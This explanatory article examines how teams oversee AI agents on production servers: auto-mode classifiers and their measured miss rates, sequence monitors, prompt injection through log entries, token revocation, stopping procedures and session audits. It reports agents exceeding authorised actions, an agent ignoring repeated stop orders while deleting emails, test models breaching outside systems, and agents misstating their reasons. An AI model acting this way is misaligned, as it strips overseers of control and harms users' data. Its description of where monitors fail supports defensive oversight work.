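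The researchers suspect this is because the developers gave their agents small tasks. An agent that finishes a small change quickly leaves little to watch, and its result is easier to check. This hypothesis wouldn't justify ignoring an hour-long repair on a live server. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the interviews took place before auto mode existed.

Most respondents in the survey by Salerno and colleagues said they step in while an agent works, but people can do that without watching it closely. Some of the interviewed developers noticed trouble from rough signs, such as an unusually long run. On the shop's server, a repair that should take an hour would look slow only after the hour was over, when the agent had already run 1,200 commands. A running count of deletions, or a list of the directories the agent has changed, would show a problem earlier and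 take seconds to read.

Reading the agent's own explanations is another shortcut, but they can be wrong. One developer estimated that agents misstate why they did something about 10% of the time, and sound so confident that the mistake is hard to spot.

If an engineer takes ten seconds to react to a bad command, an agent running 20 commands a minute will run about three more in that time. Correcting the agent is also difficult. One developer gave an agent the right information partway through, but it did not get back on track, so they had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Stopping and restarting is riskier in a server repair than in a coding task, because the agent may have just shut down the database.

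### How auto mode checks a command

An automated reviewer can keep up with the agent because the agent waits for its answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced one as a research preview several months before the company made it the default.

Anthropic's *permission modes* describes the fixed order in which Claude Code checks each command. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a prompt. In auto mode, it skips very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python command. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory (the agent's project folder). Nearly everything else, including most shell commands, goes to a second language model called the classifier.

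The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's commands, except for simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or command results. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision, and leaving out the results keeps planted instructions from reaching the classifier.

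Suppose an entry in the shop's log contains an instruction to upload the customer table to an outside address. The engineer asked for a repair and the agent is now trying to send customer data elsewhere, which is enough for the classifier to block the upload even though it never reads the entry. A separate program scans results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if something looks like a planted instruction.

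This protection leaves the classifier with less information. If a directory listing shows that a folder named `old` contains the only backups, that listing is in the agent's context but not in the classifier's input. The classifier has to evaluate the deletion from the command and the engineer's request.

The classifier judges a command in up to two steps. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, erring towards blocking. If it allows the command, the command runs. Otherwise, it looks at the same material again and reasons before answering. Anthropic tells the classifier to judge what a command would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should assess the script's contents. This addresses the problem of log entries that show only a script's name.

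By default, the classifier blocks changes to production systems, such as deployments and database migrations. It also blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Grigorev's course platform. A user can approve a blocked action in conversation, but the approval has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. For example, "go ahead and delete it" should not be enough to approve deleting a production database.

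The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If the engineer writes "don't touch the database until I've looked at it", the classifier should block commands that touch it. Lemkin's code freeze had no such enforcement. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if the software compacts the conversation and drops that message. A written rule that forbids the command would still apply.

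When the classifier blocks a command, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

An unattended run may have no user to ask. At launch, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. A team that runs repairs overnight should therefore set up its own alert for repeated blocks, or it may not learn of them until morning.

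### How often auto mode makes mistakes

Anthropic published error rates for auto mode when it explained the design. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real commands from the company's own staff. It also allowed about nine (17%) of 52 real commands in which Claude had gone beyond what a staff member wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate for commands like these could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

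Both rates reflect a tradeoff between misses and false alarms. On its own, the quick first step would miss only 6.6% of the overreaching commands but would block 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second step cuts false alarms to a twentieth of that rate but more than doubles the misses.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "free some disk space" as permission to delete the backups. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits. The company said that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, the 17% miss rate was arguably a step backwards.

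Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode's classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. It did so after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones. Anthropic reports that the miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

The 7% miss rate was measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had seen while making its changes. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12%, it would have ended near 8%, so the improvement probably applies to unfamiliar attacks too. The post gives no new false alarm rate. A classifier can miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions overall, so the 7% alone doesn't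 show how much better auto mode became at telling attacks from harmless actions.

Another outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested planted instructions for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models running auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so it had almost nothing to catch. The same tests were more informative about the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on one OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer on, though OpenAI has since released a newer version.

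Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that auto mode has solved the problem. His example is a malicious software package disguised as a normal step in running a project's tests. A reviewer that sees an ordinary installation command may be unable to tell that the package steals data.

Anthropic also gives examples of commands that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small units that run programs on a cluster of machines). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of graphics processors during training jobs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person watching a feed would have seen the first one only as it took effect. But Anthropic chose this case as a success, and it doesn't show how many similar commands got through.

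### Does auto mode reduce serious harm?

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and they came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

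Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves. People who follow that advice will use manual approval where mistakes are most serious, and the manual group could show more serious harm for that reason alone.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so comparing them can mislead if the safety systems flag one mode more often than the other. Suppose people run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the systems flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions. Then 6.3% of 100 is about six harmful sessions and 2.4% of 300 is about seven, so auto mode would have the lower percentage but slightly more harmful sessions. The post doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in either mode, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

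A person in the "manual approval" group may not have seen each harmful command, because many users had rules that let some commands run without a prompt. If some of the group's harm came from those commands, the comparison partly measures loose rules rather than poor reviewing.

The grading is another weakness. A model can apply the same scale to many sessions, but a record of blocked commands would show it which sessions used auto mode, and that could influence the grades. Anthropic does not report checking the grades against human judgement.

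One likely bias works against auto mode, because its sessions tend to go on longer without interruption and so probably contain more commands and more chances for harm. The gap per command could therefore be larger than the gap per session. The comparison agrees with the controlled test of 1,053 people and supports the view that auto mode does better than typical manual approval, but it can't establish that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

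### An independent test with ambiguous tasks

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the April 2026 version of auto mode, which Anthropic has since strengthened. They gave Claude 128 routine requests, such as cancelling old jobs on a cluster or restarting a faulty service. Each test environment contained targets that the request covered and similar ones that it did not. For example, a request might cover a user's job for one ticket but not a shared job with nearly the same name.

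The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the request authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false alarm rate of 19.8%.

| Type of action | Unauthorised | Allowed anyway | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Actions the classifier judged | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
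| All | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

The file edits skipped the check because the files were in the agent's working directory. Anthropic exempts such edits because a developer can normally review and reverse them through version control. In this test, some of the files recorded the state of the system. When the agent couldn't find the usual tool for deleting stored data, it edited the record of that data instead.

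This happened mostly in one kind of task, cleaning up stored data, where auto mode missed 78 of 84 unauthorised actions. The missing tool makes that task somewhat artificial. But auto mode also missed 37 of the 58 unauthorised actions (64%) in the other tasks, so the exemption explains only part of the result.

The classifier also seemed better at catching broad actions than narrow ones. It rarely blocked a command that deleted one branch belonging to someone else, but it was more likely to block one that deleted several. Ji and colleagues caution that differences between the tasks explain some of this pattern. If the pattern holds, the classifier would be more likely to miss the deletion of one wrong directory on the shop's server than the deletion of everything on it.

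Auto mode made little difference to how many tasks Claude completed safely. The rate was 32.8% with auto mode and 29.7% without it, a gap of four tasks out of 128. The researchers ran each task once, so chance could explain the gap. The largest gain was in tasks that involved restarting services, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

### Why 17% and 81% measure different things

Anthropic's 17% is the miss rate on actions that people had already recognised as overreach in real work. The 81% from Ji and colleagues is the miss rate on all actions that broke a strict rule, in tasks designed to make overreach easy. Suppose the shop's engineer asks the agent to delete old logs, and it also deletes a colleague's log from the same folder. Under the strict rule, that extra deletion is unauthorised. In ordinary work, people might not notice or object to it, in which case it would never enter a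 collection like Anthropic's.

The strict rule matters because people often disagree about what a request permits. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people judged whether the user had authorised each of 106 actions in simulated office work. They reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, they agreed with the study's own rule 92% of the time. Some of the "misses" in any such test are therefore actions that reasonable people would allow.

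Disagreement over wording can't explain most of the 81% miss rate, though. Auto mode missed 80.8% of the unauthorised actions even on the tasks with the most explicit instructions. Ji and colleagues had a model label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing all the disputed labels would lower the miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

The chance that a session ends in harm depends on both the miss rate and how often the agent attempts something harmful. If the repair agent attempted one harmful command in every 100 sessions, a 17% miss rate would let one through about every 590 sessions, and an 81% miss rate would let one through about every 120.

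A team can address the file exemption without knowing which rate applies to it. Most edits in the working directory are still exempt according to the current documentation, and *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested a later version of Claude Code, also describes the exemption. The team should start the agent in a folder that holds no live settings or backups. The team can also require a prompt for edits to particular files, because Claude Code applies the user's rules before the exemption.

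### A monitor that judges the whole session

Some harm is visible only across many commands. If the hijacked repair agent copies customer records 50 at a time, a single query may look like an ordinary database check, but twenty queries that work through the table in order do not. Claude Code's classifier also receives earlier commands, but it classifies only the next one, whereas a sequence monitor evaluates what the whole session is leading to.

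OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company built for a model that works by itself for very long periods. The monitor reviews the record of the session as it grows, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who looks at what happened and can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had stepped in.

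Long sessions need monitoring while they run, partly because agents can lose track of their instructions. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well as a run went on, and it trained the new model to retain them better. If the shop's engineer says at the start that the backups must stay, a monitor that retains this instruction could detect when the agent stops following it.

To test its safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It doesn't give a catch rate or false alarm rate. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the replay is weak evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar ones. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, which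 makes the results harder to interpret.

The missed cases were "low severity" partly because of luck. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it could take effect. On the shop's server, the same command could have taken the website offline.

A sequence monitor acts sooner if it reviews the session more often. Suppose it reviews the shop's session once a minute and needs ten seconds to decide. If copying starts just after one review and the monitor recognises it at the next, the agent runs about 23 commands and takes 1,150 records before the pause. If the monitor needs three reviews to recognise the pattern, the agent takes about 3,150 records. Without a monitor, the attacker in the earlier example got 30,000 records on average in a one-hour session. A monitor on this schedule would usually detect the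 deletion of the backups only after it had happened, so the shop still needs a check before each command.

### What false alarms cost

A reviewer with a low false alarm rate per command can still cause many interruptions in a long session. In the 1,200-command repair, a rate of 0.4% gives about 5 unnecessary stops, and a rate of 20% gives 240. The table assumes that exactly one command is harmful, that the reviewer has an 83% chance of catching it, and that the engineer spends 15 seconds on each stop.

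| False alarm rate | False stops | Engineer's time | Share of stops that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 5 | About 1 minute | 1 in 7 |
| 8.5% | 102 | 26 minutes | 1 in 120 |
| 20% | 240 | 1 hour | 1 in 290 |

At the highest rate, the engineer would spend the whole hour dismissing false alarms and might well dismiss the real one too.

Auto mode mostly avoids this problem by sending the block back to the agent, which tries something else. The engineer finds out only when the session reaches three blocks in a row or 20 in total and returns to manual approval. The total resets each time it triggers a return, so 240 false blocks would trigger 12 returns. Five false blocks would trigger none unless three came in a row, which may well happen, because Ji and colleagues found that the agent retried blocked commands one at a time.

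The 20% rate probably overestimates false blocks across a whole session because it comes from actions that change something, and most of the repair agent's commands only read. If 120 of the 1,200 commands make changes, a 20% rate gives 24 false blocks and one return to manual approval. Anthropic's 0.4% rate comes from ordinary work by its own staff, so a team with unfamiliar systems may see a higher rate. Ji and colleagues found that false alarms rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones, and a production server is closer to the high-risk settings.

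A sequence monitor makes fewer decisions, but each false pause takes longer to resolve. If it reviews the session once a minute and wrongly pauses it 20% of the time, it causes 12 false pauses an hour. For each one, the engineer might need to spend five minutes reading the last minute's 20 commands, so the pauses also take up an hour. OpenAI says it made its first version deliberately cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

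A paused session also has to wait for someone to answer the alert. If the monitor pauses the repair at 2 a.m. and the engineer sees the alert at 8, the shop may be offline for six hours because of a false alarm. A team that lets its monitor pause production work therefore needs someone on call. The alert should show that person the commands that led to the pause.

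## Revoking a session and stopping what it started

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not stop an agent that was clearing out her email. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to services such as email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. One command included a comment to keep looping until everything old was gone.

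Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later wrote to the agent that it stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent replied that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval. Mail in a trash folder can usually be restored, so the lasting damage may have been small.

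Yue thinks the agent lost her original instruction during compaction, because her real inbox was much larger than the one she had practised on. That could explain why it started deleting emails, but not why it ignored orders she had just typed. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told her OpenClaw's code recognises a plain "stop" message. Her longer messages may have gone to the model as ordinary text, which it could misjudge or not read in time.

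A stop is more reliable if it doesn't need the model's cooperation. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) compares an AI kill switch to an industrial emergency stop, which is controlled from outside the process it halts. Ending the processes on the Mac mini worked this way.

### The stopping procedure

If a monitor alerts the shop's engineer that the repair agent is copying customer records, the engineer should first block new commands, then remove anything that could restart the copying, and only then repair the damage.

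1. Halt the agent's loop by stopping the program that runs it, from an account the agent can't control. The model can then choose no further commands. Alone, this misses subagents, commands that are still running and anyone who has copied the agent's token.
2. Block the session at the gateway, so that it refuses commands from subagents and restarted copies too. This misses anything that reaches the server by another route, such as an SSH connection the agent opened earlier.
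3. Invalidate the session's tokens, including the refresh tokens that renew them. This works against a thief, but some services will accept the old token until it expires, and a script already running on the server may not need a token at all.
4. End the agent's processes and subagents on every machine it used, and close its open connections. If the engineer does only this, the agent can start them again.
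5. Remove scheduled jobs and any accounts, SSH keys or tokens the agent created. Skipping this step could let the copying resume the next night. Doing it first gives a running agent time to create them again.
6. Repair the damage, for example by restoring deleted files and replacing any passwords the agent read. An agent that is still running could undo the repair.

The controls for the first step may fail to stop an agent's actions. Agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, usually include ways to pause, cancel or time out a run. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested whether these controls prevent further actions from taking effect, and found failures in several independently designed frameworks. The tests used no language model, so the frameworks themselves caused the failures.

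Turning off the computer may only postpone a scheduled job. Willison notes that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, skips a scheduled task if the computer is asleep and runs it automatically when the computer wakes.

The order also matters within a single provider. AWS's *Revoke active IAM role sessions created by permission sets* starts with a policy, prepared in advance, that denies the compromised user every action. The administrator then removes the user's permissions, deletes their login session and disables the account. If the administrator disables the account before deleting the login session, they have to re-enable it to delete the session from the console. The deny policy must stay in place for at least 12 hours, because a role session can last that long and would start working again if the policy were removed.

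Disabling an agent is also safer than deleting it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends separate "suspended" and "retired" states, so that a team can cut off an agent and still keep its records.

None of these steps cancels a request that a service has already accepted. If the agent has asked the cloud provider to delete a disk, revoking its token doesn't stop the deletion. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that cancelling an accepted request needs the cooperation of the service carrying it out, and that revocation can't recall data somebody has already received. A request may also have succeeded even though the reply never arrived, so the engineer should check before repeating it. Otherwise, a customer might get the same refund twice.

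### Why a revoked token can still work

The revocation delay is the time from the order to revoke until the last system refuses the agent. It can be long because many tokens are self-contained. The issuer writes the permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it, and a service checks the signature without contacting the issuer. If the engineer revokes such a token at 10:05 and it expires at 11:00, the service may accept it for another 55 minutes.

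Short-lived tokens reduce this delay. If the engineer revokes a token at a random point in its life, half of its lifetime remains on average, which is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 5 minutes for a ten-minute one. The issuer also has to refuse to renew it. But Microsoft experimented with very short lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use without eliminating the risk.

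A service can instead check the token with the issuer on each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a standard way to do this for OAuth, a widely used system for granting access through tokens. The service sends the token to the issuer, which reports whether it is still active. Revocation then takes effect almost immediately, unless the service reuses old answers. If it reuses each answer for a minute, it can accept a revoked token for up to a minute.

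One agent running 20 commands a minute would add little work for the issuer, but a large provider would have to answer such a question for every request from every customer. Microsoft considers this too expensive, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a study of Microsoft's login system by the security company ERNW.

OAuth also has a standard revocation request, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013). A program sends the issuer a token and asks it to cancel it. If the token is a refresh token and the issuer supports cancelling access tokens, it should also cancel those that came from the same approval. But the request goes only to the issuer, so a service that checks tokens by itself will not detect the cancellation.

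The issuer accepts the request only from the program that received the token, which is awkward when that program is the agent the engineer is trying to stop. *Global Token Revocation*, a draft standard (Parecki, 2026), proposes letting a security tool ask an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens at once, so the engineer would not need the agent's help or a copy of each token.

Finally, an issuer can notify services when it revokes a session. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a "session revoked" event that an issuer sends to the services it works with. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains the standard, approved the final version in September 2025. The standard covers software as well as people. The event can include the time of the revocation, so a service can measure how late the message arrived. With these events, services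 don't have to ask the issuer about each request, but the method works only for services that have set it up.

### How many commands run before the stop takes effect

Exposure is the number of commands that run between the first harmful one and the moment the agent is stopped:

exposure = r × (time to notice + time to decide + revocation delay)

Suppose the engineer takes 2 minutes to notice the copying and 1 minute to decide to stop it, and the revocation delay is 15 minutes. At 20 commands a minute, the exposure is 20 × 18 = 360 commands. With a gateway that cuts off access in 5 seconds, the exposure is about 62 commands. At the measured average of 2.6 commands a minute, it is about 47 commands with the 15-minute delay and 8 with the gateway.

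The table combines the same three minutes for noticing and deciding with the delays that AWS and Microsoft document. It assumes that the engineer uses the method shown and that nothing else ends the session.

| Method | Longest usual delay | Exposure at 20 commands a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in the example | 5 seconds | 62 |
| AWS, denying a role's existing credentials | About 30 seconds | 70 |
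| Microsoft, pushed event | 15 minutes | 360 |
| AWS, ending a login, for applications | About 30 minutes | 660 |
| Microsoft, default token left to expire | 1 hour | 1,260 |
| AWS, ending a login, for role sessions | 12 hours | 14,460 |

The two AWS rows for ending a login describe the same action. According to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, applications check the login when they next refresh, typically within 30 minutes, but role sessions run independently until they expire. An engineer who ends the login and sees the applications close could wrongly conclude that the agent has lost its role too. Extended sessions for Kiro, the coding agent in the December outage, are also separate and can last 90 days.

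Denying the role's credentials is much faster. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes a button that blocks all credentials issued for a role before the click or within about 30 seconds after it, to allow time for the change to spread. Credentials issued later work normally, so an agent that can take on the role again regains its access. The block also affects everyone else using the role, and they may lose unsaved work. Giving each agent its own role avoids this. Alternatively, AWS's *Use a Deny policy to revoke active user permissions* shows how to prepare a denial that names one user.

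Microsoft's pushed events often take effect sooner than the 15 minutes in the table. ERNW tested four services and found that SharePoint and Teams mostly refused a revoked token within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange, the email service, often took up to 5 minutes. ERNW took only three measurements for each combination of service and event.

A bigger problem is that few Microsoft services support pushed events. ERNW checked tokens for 740 services and found that 33 did. Even for those, the program asking for a token has to request one that works with the events, and someone who has stolen an ordinary refresh token can request one that doesn't.

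Tokens that work with pushed events can last up to 28 hours, though ERNW found such long lifetimes for only 7 of the 33 services. An agent could run 33,600 commands in that time if the event never arrived. A team can bring these tokens back to 60 to 90 minutes by setting how often users must sign in.

An agent with its own identity gets less protection than one using a person's login. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities* says that pushed events for software identities work only with Microsoft Graph, the company's main interface for programs. Developers must opt in, and identities that Microsoft's cloud manages automatically aren't supported. Removing an agent from a permission group is also a poor way to stop it, because Microsoft warns that such changes can take up to a day to take effect.

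### Reducing the time people take

With the 5-second gateway, about 60 of the 62 commands run while the engineer is noticing and deciding. Halving the revocation delay would prevent less than one command, while noticing in one minute instead of two would prevent 20. If nobody is on call and the engineer notices after six hours, 7,200 commands will have run even if revocation is instant.

The decision may take longest when nobody knows who is allowed to make it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that stopping is a legal and institutional practice, and that the image of a kill switch hides this. The shop's owner could decide in advance that the engineer on call may stop any repair without asking. The owner could also let the sequence monitor cut off access through the gateway. If the once-a-minute monitor from the earlier example recognised the copying at its first review, the exposure would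 fall to about 25 commands.

Another option is to delay irreversible requests so that a revocation can take effect before they execute. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example on a blockchain. The system holds an agent's $50,000 trade for 64 blocks, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. The owner revokes the agent's rights 5 blocks after the trade request, so the revocation becomes final around block 25 and the trade fails. If the owner had waited until block 50, the revocation would have become final around block 70, after the hold had ended.

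The hold therefore has to cover the time to notice and decide as well as the revocation delay. With the gateway, that comes to 3 minutes and 5 seconds, so the shop could hold every request to delete a backup for 4 minutes. This would protect even against a single destructive command. Holding the hundreds of ordinary commands in a repair would be less practical, since each might have to wait for the one before it.

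### When a sudden stop does damage

Suppose that, as part of the repair, the agent moves 40,000 orders to a new table, deleting each one from the old table after copying it. If the engineer stops the agent halfway, each table holds 20,000 orders, and a website that reads only one table would be missing half of them. A database can prevent this if the agent groups the changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. But a transaction in one database doesn't cover changes the agent has made elsewhere, such as to a settings file.

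Pausing the session lets the current command finish and holds the next one. This suits an agent that has misunderstood its task, because the engineer can check what it has done and then correct it or end the session. Pausing doesn't stop a thief who is using a copied token. It also doesn't stop a script that is already moving all 40,000 orders in a loop, because the agent's software handles the whole script as one command.

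Read-only access is suitable when the agent's changes are the problem but the engineer still wants its help. The agent could list the orders it has moved, and the engineer could compare the list with the database. The database's permissions should enforce the restriction, because an agent that has ignored one instruction may ignore another. Read-only access is the wrong choice when the agent is copying customer records, because it can copy them without write access.

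Sometimes it is better to let the agent finish. If the migration needs three more minutes and a half-finished one would take two hours to repair by hand, waiting lets the agent run up to 60 more commands but saves most of the two hours. That is reasonable when the engineer only wants to end a slow repair. If the agent may be following a planted instruction, or if data is leaving the server, the engineer should stop the agent at once and accept the half-finished migration. That decision is easier if the team has already written and tested a recovery script that runs from a separate account.

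### Measuring the delay in a drill

A team should measure its revocation delay, because documentation can be wrong about a particular setup. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a software identity in Microsoft's system whose token kept working for almost a day after the writer deleted the identity. According to Microsoft's documentation, this should not have happened. The writer suspected that licensing was involved.

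For a drill, the team needs a test copy of the server and a small program that makes one harmless request every second by each route the real agent uses. For the shop, those routes would be the gateway, a direct SSH connection, the cloud provider and the database. The program should use the same kinds of token as the agent. It should also start a background process and schedule a job for ten minutes later, and both should write the time to a file.

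The engineer then carries out the stopping procedure and records when it began. The revocation delay is the time from the revocation order to the last successful request on the slowest route. If the gateway refuses requests after 4 seconds but the database accepts the token for 40 minutes, the delay is 40 minutes. The test should run longer than the longest token lifetime, because access can return when the program renews a token or someone removes a block too early. Any later entry in either file means the procedure missed a process or a job.

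ERNW used a similar method, sending a request every 10 seconds until the service refused one. That interval is short enough to measure a delay of several minutes, but too long to show whether a gateway takes 5 seconds or 10 to start refusing requests.

A team can separately test how the agent responds to being told to stop. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent receives a halt message partway through a routine server check over SSH. The researchers record how many more commands it runs, if any, and whether its final message mentions the halt. A team can use the same measures, but a good result shouldn't replace any step of the procedure, which has to work when the agent ignores the message.

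One fast drill is weak evidence that future stops will be fast. Even if three drills all finish within a minute, up to 63% of future stops could take longer, at 95% confidence. Ten such drills lower that limit to 26%, and thirty lower it to about 10%. These figures assume that the drills resemble real stops, so the team should repeat them after changing the agent's tools or tokens. A drill that the on-call engineer doesn't know is coming also measures the time to notice and decide.

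The team can then compare the result with the exposure it will accept. If the agent runs 20 commands a minute and the limit is 100, the whole stop can take no more than 5 minutes. If people need 3 minutes to do their part, the slowest route has to block the agent within the other 2. If a route takes longer, the team can shorten the life of its tokens, have the service check with the issuer, or close the route and send its commands through the gateway.

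## Checking afterwards whether the oversight worked

Fast revocation only helps if somebody knows there is something to stop. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during security tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment had left the connection open.

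According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its test records on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack two days earlier rather than by an alert. By the next day it had found all three breaches, which had gone unnoticed for roughly three months. It reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

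That search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a fourth breach, from January, because it overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the breach in August while assembling records for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that remained. This review found the same four breaches and no others as severe.

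According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally used a program to review only a sample of the records afterwards. The runs with breaches each contained 10 to 34 hours of active work. At 2.6 commands a minute, 34 hours comes to about 5,300 commands, which would take one person about 22 hours to read.

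### What a session record must hold

Suppose the shop discovers three weeks after the repair that its backups are gone. Someone who wasn't there has to work out which command deleted them, who allowed it and whether anyone could have stopped it. NIST's catalogue of security controls specifies that log entries should establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who was involved. An ordinary server log covers most of this for a single command, but an agent session needs a fuller record.

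| Part of the record | What to keep | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Who approved what and when, the text they saw, how long they took, the limits they set | Nobody can tell whether the approver could have seen the danger |
| Commands | Exact text, time, account and server, with the contents of any script as it ran | Nobody can tell what a script did if the file has changed since |
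| Results | Output, errors and what changed | A failed deletion looks like a successful one |
| Subagents | Which agent started each one, the task it received, its own commands | Part of the work is missing from the log |
| Blocks | The blocked command, the rule, what the agent tried next, any override | A successful workaround looks like an ordinary command |
| Renewals | Who renewed the session, the backlog at that moment, the new limits | A ten-second renewal looks like a review |

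Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that when several agents are involved, no single log contains the whole chain of decisions. They recommend that whenever one agent hands work to another, the software should write a readable note giving the objective, sender, receiver, task and relevant context.

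The record also has to be kept where the agent can't reach it. An agent that deletes old logs to free disk space could delete the log of its own session. The gateway can send each entry to a separate machine as the command runs. The recorded results may include passwords and customer details, so the shop should also restrict who can read them.

Complete session records are little use if some sessions were never recorded. Anthropic's first search failed because its list of runs was incomplete. To find missing sessions, a team can compare its archive with an independent count, such as the model provider's bill. If the bill shows 412 sessions and the archive holds 398, the team needs to find the other 14.

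Reid and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use the records. A team would pick some finished work at random and ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. It would then measure how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take, which handoffs they miss and how confident they feel. The proposal has no reported results yet, but it would be easy to try, and finding reviewers who are confident but wrong would be a useful warning.

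### Reading a long record

Reading all 1,200 commands from the shop's repair takes five hours. An engineer with one hour should start with the riskiest, such as those that changed something. If 120 commands did, reading them takes 30 minutes.

The other 1,080 only read information, and many will be nearly identical. If a program sorts them into 30 groups by tool and directory, reading one example from each takes under 8 minutes. The size of a group can reveal a problem that no single command does, such as 600 queries to the customer table. But a group can also hide an odd command, such as a read of the password file among 200 reads of settings files, so the small and unusual groups are worth reviewing separately.

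That leaves time for a random sample of about 59 of the 1,080 reads. If all 59 are harmless, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the reads were harmful, assuming they would recognise a harmful one. That still allows for as many as 53 harmful reads. If only one read was harmful, the sample had about a 5% chance of including it. Random sampling can show that the risk ranking misses a whole category of commands, but it is a poor way to find a single harmful one.

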